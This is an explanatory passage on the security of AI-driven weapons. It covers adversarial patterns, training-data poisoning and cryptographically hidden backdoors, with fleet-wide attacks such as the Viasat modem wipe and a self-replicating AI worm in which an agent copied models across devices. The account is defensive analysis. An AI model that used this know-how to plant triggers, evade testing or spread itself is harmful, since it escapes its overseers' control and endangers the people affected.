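Most AI-driven weapons in use today carry simple object detectors, which cannot read. Burbano and colleagues say their attack is impossible against such systems. That protects a drone like the Molniya from written orders, though not from printed patterns. The risk is greater for software that uses a vision-language model to search drone video or describe it to commanders, because the words on a rooftop sign could end up in a report. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that models that turn pictures and language directly into movement may follow a dangerous instruction that separate defences for vision and language would both miss.

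Several sensors are harder to fool than one. A printed pattern may not show up on a thermal camera, which measures heat. How much this helps depends on how the weapon combines its sensors. Suppose a pattern hides a truck from the colour camera 50 percent of the time and, independently, from the thermal camera 10 percent of the time. If the weapon attacks when either camera finds a target, the pattern prevents an attack only 5 percent of the time. If both cameras must find the target, it prevents an attack 55 percent of the time. A decoy that fools the two cameras at the same rates would draw an attack 55 percent of the time under the first rule and 5 percent under the second, so the rule that makes a weapon harder to hide from also makes it easier to lure. Attackers can also design for several sensors at once. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on self-driving systems that aimed to hide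 objects from both a camera and *lidar*, which measures distance with a laser.

Software that looks for signs of an attack has done badly against attackers who know about it. When Xie and colleagues adapted their umbrella to evade three published defences, one defence's detection rate fell from 61 to 3 percent, another's fell from 89 to 52 percent, and the third missed the attack at every setting they tried.

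The US military has paid for research on such defences for years. DARPA (2019) described a commonly cited case in which software for a self-driving car mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The agency created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find defences that work against more than a few known attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, attacks now require less knowledge of the model and are more effective against defences. The programme produced Armory, a test bed on which researchers can run a defence against many attacks and see whether its results hold up, according to DARPA (2021). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. A DARPA official called its defences state of the art, but even state-of-the-art defences in this field can fail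 against a determined attacker.

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to find out how much these attacks matter in combat. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratory conditions, with complete control over the data and access to the model. According to DARPA's description of SABER, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

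DARPA's SABER programme is assembling a red team to attack autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within about three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, the drone has colour and thermal cameras, and the team must consider effects on more than one sensor. The team will also get different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much inside knowledge helps. These are the right conditions to test, but DARPA's announcements describe plans rather than results.

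### Missing a target and hitting the wrong one

Nearly all the tests on cars and pedestrians measured whether a pattern could hide something. Woo and Lee state that their attack aims to lower the detector's confidence, not to make it mistake one object for another. Hiding is also the easier goal for a defender, who can put a pattern on his own truck or simply cover it with a tarpaulin.

Making a weapon strike its owner's side is much harder in the field, although in the linear example the attacker could raise a score as easily as lower it by reversing every change. He would have to get a pattern onto or near one of the enemy's own vehicles and have it in view when the weapon is choosing a target. An attacker who tampered with the training data could plant a hidden trigger for this purpose, but he would still have to get the trigger into view at the right moment.

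The measured result closest to hijacking an AI-driven weapon is the police-car test, in which a sign made GPT-4o pick the wrong car 91 percent of the time. It shows that an attacker can choose what such a model singles out. But the pictures were simulated, and the drone's task was to follow the car, not attack it.

Attackers may have an easier method that doesn't require a pattern. A detector trained to find military trucks may not be able to tell whose truck it has found, especially in Ukraine, where both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. If false positioning signals bring a weapon using this detector back over its own side's lines, it could attack a friendly truck even with its vision working perfectly. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that "we haven't fully explored" how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

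## Hidden triggers planted during training

Printed patterns and misleading signs exploit weaknesses that a recognition model already has, but someone who can tamper with the model before its owner receives it can add a weakness they choose. *Poisoning* is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a program or model that occurs only in response to a chosen *trigger*, such as a word, a shape or a combination of objects.

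### How a model learns a second rule

According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), the attacker usually adds the trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the answer he wants. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 pictures of vehicles and empty ground, and an attacker has slipped in 250 pictures of trucks with a white triangle on the roof, all labelled "empty ground". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Everything in those 250 pictures except the triangle is typical of a truck, so the model can only match their labels by learning that a white triangle means empty ground. It also learns what trucks look like.

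In the linear example from the previous section, a picture counted as a truck if it scored above zero, and the truck scored +0.6. A poisoned version might have one more term, worth −2 when the triangle is present and 0 when it isn't. The truck would then score −1.4 with a triangle on its roof. Pictures without a triangle would score the same as before, so the model would look as accurate as a clean one. A real network mixes the triangle rule with the original one across millions of weights, so nobody can find it simply by reading them.

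Unlike the designer of an adversarial patch, an attacker who poisons a model's training can choose the pattern first and teach the model to react to it, so the pattern can be large and plain. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) lists an earlier attack on face recognition that used black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses as triggers.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

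If a trigger appears by chance in one input in a billion, a million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of including it. A tester would need about 3 billion random tests for a 95 percent chance. An attacker can make a trigger this rare by requiring three features at once, each of which appears independently in one picture in a thousand.

Even a tester who came across the trigger would probably not notice it. A model that is right 95 percent of the time makes 50,000 mistakes in a million tests, and the backdoor would add one more.

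*Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack* describes a fictional business scenario in which a buyer hires someone to train a mushroom detector and accepts it if its accuracy on a set of test pictures reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer delivers a model that reaches that level but misclassifies pictures containing his trigger. A defence ministry that accepted a target recogniser on accuracy alone would make the same mistake as the buyer.

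### How few poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

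The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. If the attack had required 0.1 percent, the share assumed in an earlier study, the attacker would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

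A trigger that produces gibberish can only stop a system from being useful. It could disable software that summarises reports for commanders at a bad moment, but it could not be used to choose a target. In smaller experiments, the team also tested triggers with more specific effects. One made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, while a similar-looking phrase had no effect. The team planted others during *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular job. These made a model obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

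It is still unclear how much of this applies to weapons. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. The team did not test whether any trigger planted early would survive the safety training that companies give their models before release, and they point out that they therefore have not demonstrated a complete attack. All the models process language, while the detectors in most AI-driven weapons process pictures. The fine-tuning result is probably the most relevant, because a weapon-maker might well download a general model and fine-tune it on military pictures. That result suggests that adding more clean pictures would not reliably protect the weapon-maker.

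### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor from even the best tester. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

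The first method uses a *digital signature*, which devices also use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a secret key and publishes a second key. Anyone can use the published key to check the signature, but it doesn't help them forge one. The dishonest trainer builds this kind of check into the model, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get a normal answer, while an input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the trainer wants.

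Suppose a signature is valid only if 128 bits are all correct. A random input would pass about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding a valid signature.

This method works on any model. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them. The backdoor is *black-box* undetectable, meaning that a tester who can only feed in inputs and read the answers can't tell the model from a clean one. A tester who can read the weights might spot the signature check, since the team didn't try to hide it, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing several such inputs wouldn't help the tester make another.

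The second method is undetectable in the *white-box* sense, meaning that even a tester with all the weights and the training data cannot detect it. The team proved this only for some simple networks, in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the final layer. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and the right procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Anyone who knows the regularity can make a small change to an input that flips the output of every first-layer unit, which flips the model's answer. Telling these numbers from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem about grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers. However, anyone who has seen one triggered input can learn the secret from it and trigger the backdoor too.

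The team left open whether a white-box backdoor could survive in networks whose layers are all trained, as in most modern networks. They did show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by the standard method doesn't change it, which would protect a signature check from fine-tuning. But an owner who tried to fine-tune such a model should notice that it wasn't learning.

A signature is also much easier to put into a file than into a physical scene, because it depends on the exact values of the input, and a camera's noise and blur would change many of them. The team says error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate small disturbances, but a pattern seen from the air may lose too much detail for that to help. A signature is therefore a greater threat to command software that accepts images and documents from outside than to a drone filming a rooftop.

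### What defenders can still do

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who only poisons the training data can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. The model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model, and the backdoor wouldn't work.

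Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a high number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models did no better than chance on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

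However, the defender needs many examples of the trigger, and an army may not have any until the enemy has used it. *Trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to find inputs that set off a backdoor, can sometimes supply them. In Kaneko's experiments, this worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases. When the trigger required ten phrases together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The result is therefore more useful to an army that has captured some triggered inputs than to one deciding whether to trust a new model.

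The most extensive practical work on finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Its organisers asked teams to find backdoors in models that somebody else had trained, as many buyers would have to. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach but takes much more computing power. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models.

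TrojAI also found that models develop triggers by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Military recognisers may have such shortcuts too. Neural networks are now standard for recognising targets in images from synthetic aperture radar, which maps the ground with radio waves. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) notes that the background around a target noticeably affects the networks' output. A tester who finds a trigger may therefore be unable to tell whether someone planted it.

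A model's owner may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. An owner who has tried to clean a model can't be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

Two members of the 2022 team later looked for a way to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of sums, scattered at random. To get *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this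 with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

This works because addition has a known structure, so the user can replace a question that may be sabotaged with random ones that mostly aren't. The team proved similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Whether a picture contains a tank is not known to follow any of these forms. In the basic version for straight-line relationships, errors also grow roughly in proportion to the number of input values, and even a small picture has thousands of pixels. The team calls its results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work in practice.

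### Who could plant a trigger in a target recogniser

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes research showing that backdoors can enter through outsourced data, outsourced training and downloaded models that a developer then fine-tunes. Most of this research concerns models that classify whole images. Attacks on detectors, which find objects within an image as an AI-driven weapon must, are more recent.

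A *record of origin* lists where a file came from and who has changed it, often with a digital signature to prove that nobody has altered the file since. The table applies this to a target recogniser, and its last two columns are inferences from how such records work.

| Who plants the trigger | What a record of origin can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier of pictures or labels | Which batch came from which supplier | Whether somebody doctored the batch before the record began |
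| A contractor who trains the model | Which data and program the contractor says it used | Whether the contractor told the truth |
| An insider at the weapon-maker | Who changed which file | Changes that were part of the insider's job |
| The maker of a downloaded model | That the file is the one its maker published | What the maker put in it |

Records are an effective way to rule out a stranger swapping a file on its way to the factory. An owner who finds poison in one batch of pictures can also use them to look up every model trained on it. But an accurate record can lead back to a dishonest source, or to an honest one that someone else had tampered with. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. A record would correctly list Wikipedia as the source of that text without showing that it had been manipulated.

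The buyer could ask for proof that the contractor really ran the agreed training on the agreed data. Cryptographic methods can provide this, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof would not catch the white-box backdoor either, unless the buyer also supplied or checked the random numbers. It is hardest to use when the buyer has hired the contractor for expertise and doesn't know what the right training would be.

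Inspecting the data works much better for a small collection than for a large one. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, assuming ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. With the 20,000 vehicle pictures, an inspector who checked 500 at random would have a 99.8 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, and a truck labelled "empty ground" is easy to notice. A weapon-maker can therefore do a lot to protect the military pictures it collects itself, but much less about a general model that it downloads and fine-tunes, because somebody else chose that model's original training data.

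Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with careful data selection, red-teaming, input filtering and monitoring during use. For an autonomous drone out of radio contact, the checks before launch matter more than the monitoring.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier

In 2026 the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might interfere with Claude, an AI model the military depended on. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government argued, among other things, that Anthropic could keep backdoor access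 to its technology after deployment. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, rejected this argument. She found that Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems and that the government was punishing the company for its criticism, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority noted that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not question Anthropic's intentions but considered them irrelevant to the risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed,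 that another court had already found the parallel designation unlawful, and that it was considering further review.

As these outlets describe the rulings, neither found that Anthropic had planted a hidden trigger in Claude. The two courts also considered partly different risks. An owner can cut off a supplier's access to a deployed model by running it on isolated computers, but this does not remove a restriction trained into the model. Lin wrote that Anthropic's technology was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box'" model.

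## One flaw in every unit: satellite modems and walking robots

Drones that run the same software share its flaws, whether a backdoor in the target recogniser, an ordinary security hole, or a secret key that the maker has put in every unit. An attacker who finds one of these in a captured drone may be able to use it against the whole fleet, perhaps all at once. The best public evidence for this comes from satellite modems and commercial robots, not weapons.

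### One weapon and a thousand

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term *damage potential* for the damage a failing autonomous weapon can do before anybody stops it. This depends on the weapon's armament, targets and range, how fast it attacks, and how long its owner takes to correct it. Identical weapons probably share any flaw, so Scharre says armed forces must consider the combined damage potential of all the weapons of one type in use at the same time.

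A formula summarizes much of his argument. The number of wrong attacks can't exceed the number of units times the attacks each can make per hour times the hours until the owner regains control, and it can't exceed the ammunition aboard. The table shows these limits for an imaginary reusable drone that carries six missiles and can attack four targets an hour, and for a one-way drone.

| Case | Most wrong attacks by one weapon | By a thousand |
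|---|---|---|
| Reusable drone, control regained after 30 minutes | 2 | 2,000 |
| Reusable drone, control regained after 15 minutes | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reusable drone, control never regained | 6 | 6,000 |
| One-way drone, control never regained | 1 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and a real fleet would do less damage because some drones would be on the ground or find nothing to attack. For one-way drones, the damage depends more on how many are in the air than on how many are in storage. If a force launches 50 at a time and the first wave turns back on its own side, the crews will presumably stop launching, which limits the attack to those 50 drones.

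A fault is also more likely to cause harm the longer a weapon stays in the air. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars and can each destroy only one. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has already chosen. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours looking for one. If the same fault made both mistake friendly equipment for enemy radar, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to come across some, and its crew might have no way to recall it.

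A weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack is safer, because the operator can refuse the next attack after one mistake. This protection is much weaker if an intruder controls the command software and can change what the operator sees.

Sharing a flaw makes a disaster far more likely, even if it doesn't raise the average damage. Suppose each of 1,000 weapons has a 1 percent chance of being hijacked this year. If each weapon has its own flaws, the owner will lose about ten, and the chance of losing 30 or more is less than one in a million. If all 1,000 share one flaw, the average loss is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance of losing all of them.

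Scharre thinks human soldiers are safer in this respect because thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas computers can easily do so. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard systems all shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Nobody had attacked them, but a flaw that an enemy could trigger at will would affect identical aircraft in the same way.

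The hours until the owner regains control are the hardest part of the formula to estimate. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover it. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the indicator for that valve had failed. An intruder could cause the same confusion on purpose. Scharre compares a weapon that no longer obeys commands to a mad guard dog. Even if a fleet of such weapons never fires, it can be a serious problem for its owner, because nobody can safely move through the area it patrols.

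### How an intruder disabled tens of thousands of modems

The American company Viasat sells satellite internet access, and some of its European customers connect through a satellite called KA-SAT. At 03:02 UTC (05:02 in Ukraine) on 24 February 2022, as Russia's invasion was beginning, several modems in Ukraine started flooding the network with traffic. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the flood made it hard for other modems to stay online. When engineers forced the flooding modems off the network, others took their place, and this went on for several hours.

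Meanwhile, the number of connected modems was slowly falling. At about 04:15 it began to fall much faster, and over the next 45 minutes large numbers of modems went offline across much of Europe. In total, tens of thousands disconnected and did not try to reconnect, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine.

The intruders had got in through a misconfigured *VPN appliance*, a device that lets authorised staff reach a company's internal network from outside. Aerospace America reports that two independent investigations, one at Johns Hopkins University and one by the Spanish researcher Ruben Santamarta, also found that the attacker entered through a VPN appliance. From the appliance, the intruders reached the part of the network that engineers use to manage the modems and sent genuine management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that each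 modem needed to join the network.

Viasat found no sign that anyone had altered the modems' software or tampered with them before delivery. The modems accepted the commands because the commands came from the right network. In this report's terms, the intruders took over the modems but used them only for denial. They needed one mistake in one device, and attacking a thousand more modems would have taken almost no extra work.

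A factory reset could repair an affected modem, and some recovered after an over-the-air update, but for many customers a new modem was quicker. By 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors. Recovery took weeks, even though the attack had taken only minutes to carry out and hadn't permanently damaged anything.

The attack also mattered to the war. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the invasion. It also lists a Washington Post report that American officials blamed the Russian military.

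KA-SAT's customers were divided into separate partitions, which confined the damage to one consumer partition that another company, Skylogic, ran for Viasat. Government users and aircraft or ships on the same satellite kept their service, as did customers on Viasat's other networks. Partitioning limits the number of units in Scharre's measure, even when the owner doesn't know which flaw the attacker will use.

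The network that prepares and updates a force's drones is a similar weak point. An intruder in that network might not be able to send the drones anywhere useful, but he could perhaps erase something they need to start. If he did this on the morning of an invasion, the owner would have to repair or replace the drones when they were needed most.

### Unitree's shared keys

Unitree is a Chinese company that makes walking robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. The robot encrypts this connection, but every unit of three humanoid models, the G1, H1 and R1, uses the same key. The flaw also affects two four-legged models.

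An attacker can find the shared 128-bit key in a robot of his own instead of trying an average of about 10³⁸ keys to guess it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues extracted another shared key, which protects the robot's settings files, from the G1's main program.

The shared Bluetooth key alone would let an attacker communicate with the robot. The set-up program also failed to check what it received, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could make it run commands with full control of the operating system, and then install a backdoor. Several versions of the robot's software had the flaw.

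An attacker who took over one robot would also control its Bluetooth radio. In principle, the attacker could use that radio to take over another robot within range, then use that robot to reach the next. The brief does not report a test of this. If it worked, the attack could spread through a warehouse full of robots, but it would be a slow way to reach robots in different cities.

The maker's servers would be a better route to the whole fleet. The G1 connects to them within five seconds of starting, and one of the connections belongs to the program that handles updates. The team installed an AI agent on a robot and had it look for ways to attack the servers from there. The servers refused anonymous logins. The agent prepared logins using the robot's own credentials, but the team didn't send them for ethical reasons, so the test doesn't show whether they would have given the agent any control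 over other robots. The team told Unitree about its findings before publishing them, and the brief records no reply.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which developed the AI agent used in the test. The brief ends by recommending such security agents as the way to protect robots, so the company stands to gain from alarming results. But the shared key is real. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who work elsewhere, independently exploited the Bluetooth flaw and published their work, and anyone who owns one of the robots could check it.

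Some of the other claims are less well supported. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer report on the same robot, says that the G1 sends audio and visual data to outside servers. The shorter brief calls the robot a "trojan horse" but says that the team's limited inspection could not confirm that it sends such data. The team mostly captured data about the robot's own condition, such as battery levels and joint temperatures. A table in the brief also credits the G1 with having no secrets built into its software, which contradicts the brief's main finding.

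The researchers nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, other makers' robots may have worse problems. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a review that found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot as of 2025, though that may be only because few people owned one. He lists reconnaissance and bomb disposal among the jobs in which humanoids were entering limited trials.

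Manufacturers are tempted to use a shared key because the factory can then load the same software on every unit and any technician can service any of them. Builders who have to make thousands of drones a month face at least as much pressure to use one, but their drones crash in enemy territory, where the enemy can take them apart.

### A worm that carries its own AI model

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without further help from its author. Ordinary worms fail when a machine differs from what the author expected. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's red team published experiments testing whether a worm that carried an AI model could work out how to run on unfamiliar machines.

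A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. These included Nvidia's Jetson Nano, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The Nano is a small board from the same family as the computer in the Molniya drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The team also linked 15 cheap Android TV boxes to run a larger model, which produced only 0.39 *tokens*, or pieces of words, per second.

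In another test, the team put an AI agent on one of eight simulated Android devices and left the others without password protection. Only one of the models, GLM-5.2, could find the next device, copy the files over, start a model there and repeat the process without help. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a different, much smaller model on the devices.

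Anthropic showed that a large model can spread a small one and that a small model can set itself up on new hardware, but not that a small model can do the whole job alone. Based on the general pace of AI progress, the company projects that models of about 30 billion parameters could be good enough to do so by the end of 2026.

Such a worm would still be slow. Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on the TV boxes, while an ordinary worm can start work within seconds. Copying files of several gigabytes would also create a lot of traffic for defenders to notice. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, infections would probably double over days, not minutes. If they doubled every two days, the worm would take about 20 days to spread from one machine to 1,000. The intruders in Viasat's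 network disabled far more than 1,000 modems in under an hour, because their attack didn't have to spread from modem to modem.

These limits may not last. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The computer in a modern drone is also faster than a $55 TV box.

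Nobody in these experiments attacked a drone or a robot. Giuseppe Serio, an executive at the vehicle-security company Upstream, points out in Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* that a worm still needs a way into each machine. He thinks robots that share a network and a management system would be easier to get into than well-separated vehicles. The Molniya had no antenna, so nothing could infect it in flight. A worm would have a better chance on the ground, where crews connect many drones to the same computer.

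Serio also says that infecting a machine's AI computer doesn't automatically give an attacker control of its steering and brakes, because separate controllers often handle those. But that separation can fail. Scharre notes that in 2015 two hackers showed they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road.

### Whether an attacker could turn a whole fleet on its owner

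*Subverting Skynet* (2022), a paper on autonomous weapons by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, argues that enemies can exploit flaws to degrade or disable such weapons, or even turn them against their makers. It names three ways to do this: manipulating the algorithm during design, poisoning the training data, and manipulating the objects the weapon reacts to. Viasat's intruders used a different method, going through a management network whose commands every unit accepted.

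Maschmeyer found no technical fix but suggested two strategic ones. An army could use counterintelligence to catch saboteurs early, or keep enough forces under human control to defeat its own autonomous weapons if they were turned against it. Both would make the weapons less useful, and he concluded that the difficulties outweighed the benefits for now. Russia and Ukraine have since gone ahead with them. The second remedy might be easier for them than he expected, since both already have extensive defences against drones, although their gunners would first have to realise that the returning drones were hostile.

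Maschmeyer's broader work on subversion gives some reason for calm. He argues that an attacker who works by subversion has trouble achieving speed, force and control at the same time. The cases here mostly fit that argument. Viasat's intruders were very fast once they began, but they affected tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe as well as several thousand in Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines. If the attackers wanted to affect only Ukraine, they had poor control, though they may not have cared. Someone who attacks a Unitree robot over Bluetooth has excellent control, but only of one robot at a time. Anthropic's worm might eventually reach many machines, but slowly.

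Disabling a fleet is much easier than turning it against its owner. One command can erase the same data in every unit, and the attacker doesn't need to know where any of them are. To make 1,000 drones hit their own side, the attacker would have to change their targets without crashing them, and wait until many were in the air. If the change took effect immediately, the first affected drone to fly, perhaps on a training flight, would reveal the attack.

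But autonomy makes one part of the attacker's job easier. An attacker has to steer a remotely flown drone all the way to the target. An autonomous weapon flies and searches on its own, so the attacker may only have to change where it searches or what it classifies as an enemy. That is a small change to a file that a ground station copies to every drone. Maschmeyer's trade-off is therefore probably weaker for autonomous weapons than for the modems, and it will get weaker as the weapons become more capable.

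Even a partly successful attack could be very damaging. Vignard warned that if ten drones out of 1,000 turned on their owner, he would have to ground the other 990 until he knew why.

### What separate keys and mixed software would cost

If every unit had its own key, an attacker who extracted the key from a captured robot or drone would gain access only to that unit. The owner would have to keep track of 1,000 keys instead of one, which is easy for a computer but harder for a crew that must quickly take over another crew's drones. The list of keys would also need protection, since anyone who stole it could access the whole fleet.

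Drones that communicate with each other are harder to organise. If every pair among 1,000 drones had its own key, the fleet would need 499,500 keys. A compromise is to divide the fleet into 50 groups of 20 and give each group its own key. An enemy who captures one drone can then eavesdrop on up to 19 others or send them false messages, but cannot do either to the remaining 980.

Digital signatures solve much of the problem for orders, because the secret key stays at headquarters and the enemy can't forge an order with anything he finds in the wreckage. But neither signatures nor separate keys would necessarily have helped Viasat. The intruders were inside the network that sends genuine commands, and a system that signs orders automatically would have signed theirs too.

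Running different software on different drones limits the damage from flaws that keys can't address. Suppose an enemy has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable hole in any one version of a drone's software. If all 1,000 drones run the same version, he has a 10 percent chance of being able to attack them all. If the owner splits them evenly among four versions with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to one in 10,000. But the chance that the enemy can attack at least 250 of them rises to 34 percent, and the average loss stays at 100 drones. For an army, a larger risk of losing a quarter of its drones is usually better than a smaller risk of losing them all, because it can still fight with the rest.

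Different versions rarely have entirely unrelated flaws. Programmers copy code from each other, as the makers of AI servers did, and different systems often run the same application. In September 2026 a company called Calif Research demonstrated a worm that spread through calls on the messaging app WeChat, infecting both iPhones and Android phones, despite their different operating systems, without anyone answering. The company says its team, working with AI, found the bug and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week (quoted in Willison, 2026).

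Mixed weapons also have to work together, which tends to bring shared code back in. Ten systems that each use their own message format need 45 translators, one for every pair. If they all adopt a common format, each needs only one translator. But the builders will probably all use the same library to read the messages, and a hole in that library exposes all ten systems. The owner also has to test and repair each version and train people to use it. A small army that can barely keep one version patched could end up with four badly maintained ones, each with more than a 10 percent chance of having a usable hole.

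AI may also reduce the protection that this expense buys. Mixed software has protected fleets partly because an attacker had to write a new exploit for each version, and few had the people to do it. Serio expects AI to take over some of that work, and one of the small models that Anthropic tested has already set itself up on eight kinds of hardware. The protection from dividing the management network, as KA-SAT's operators had done, doesn't depend on attackers being short of programmers. A divided network is less convenient for the owner, because no single engineer can update or command the whole fleet at once.

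## The helicopter with mathematically proven software

Separate keys and divided networks limit the damage from a security hole but leave the hole in place. For a small program, engineers can go further and prove mathematically that certain kinds of hole don't exist. The best evidence that this works on an aircraft comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme. Its red team took over a helicopter's computers in 2013 but could not do it again after engineers rebuilt the software.

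### How a proof covers every input

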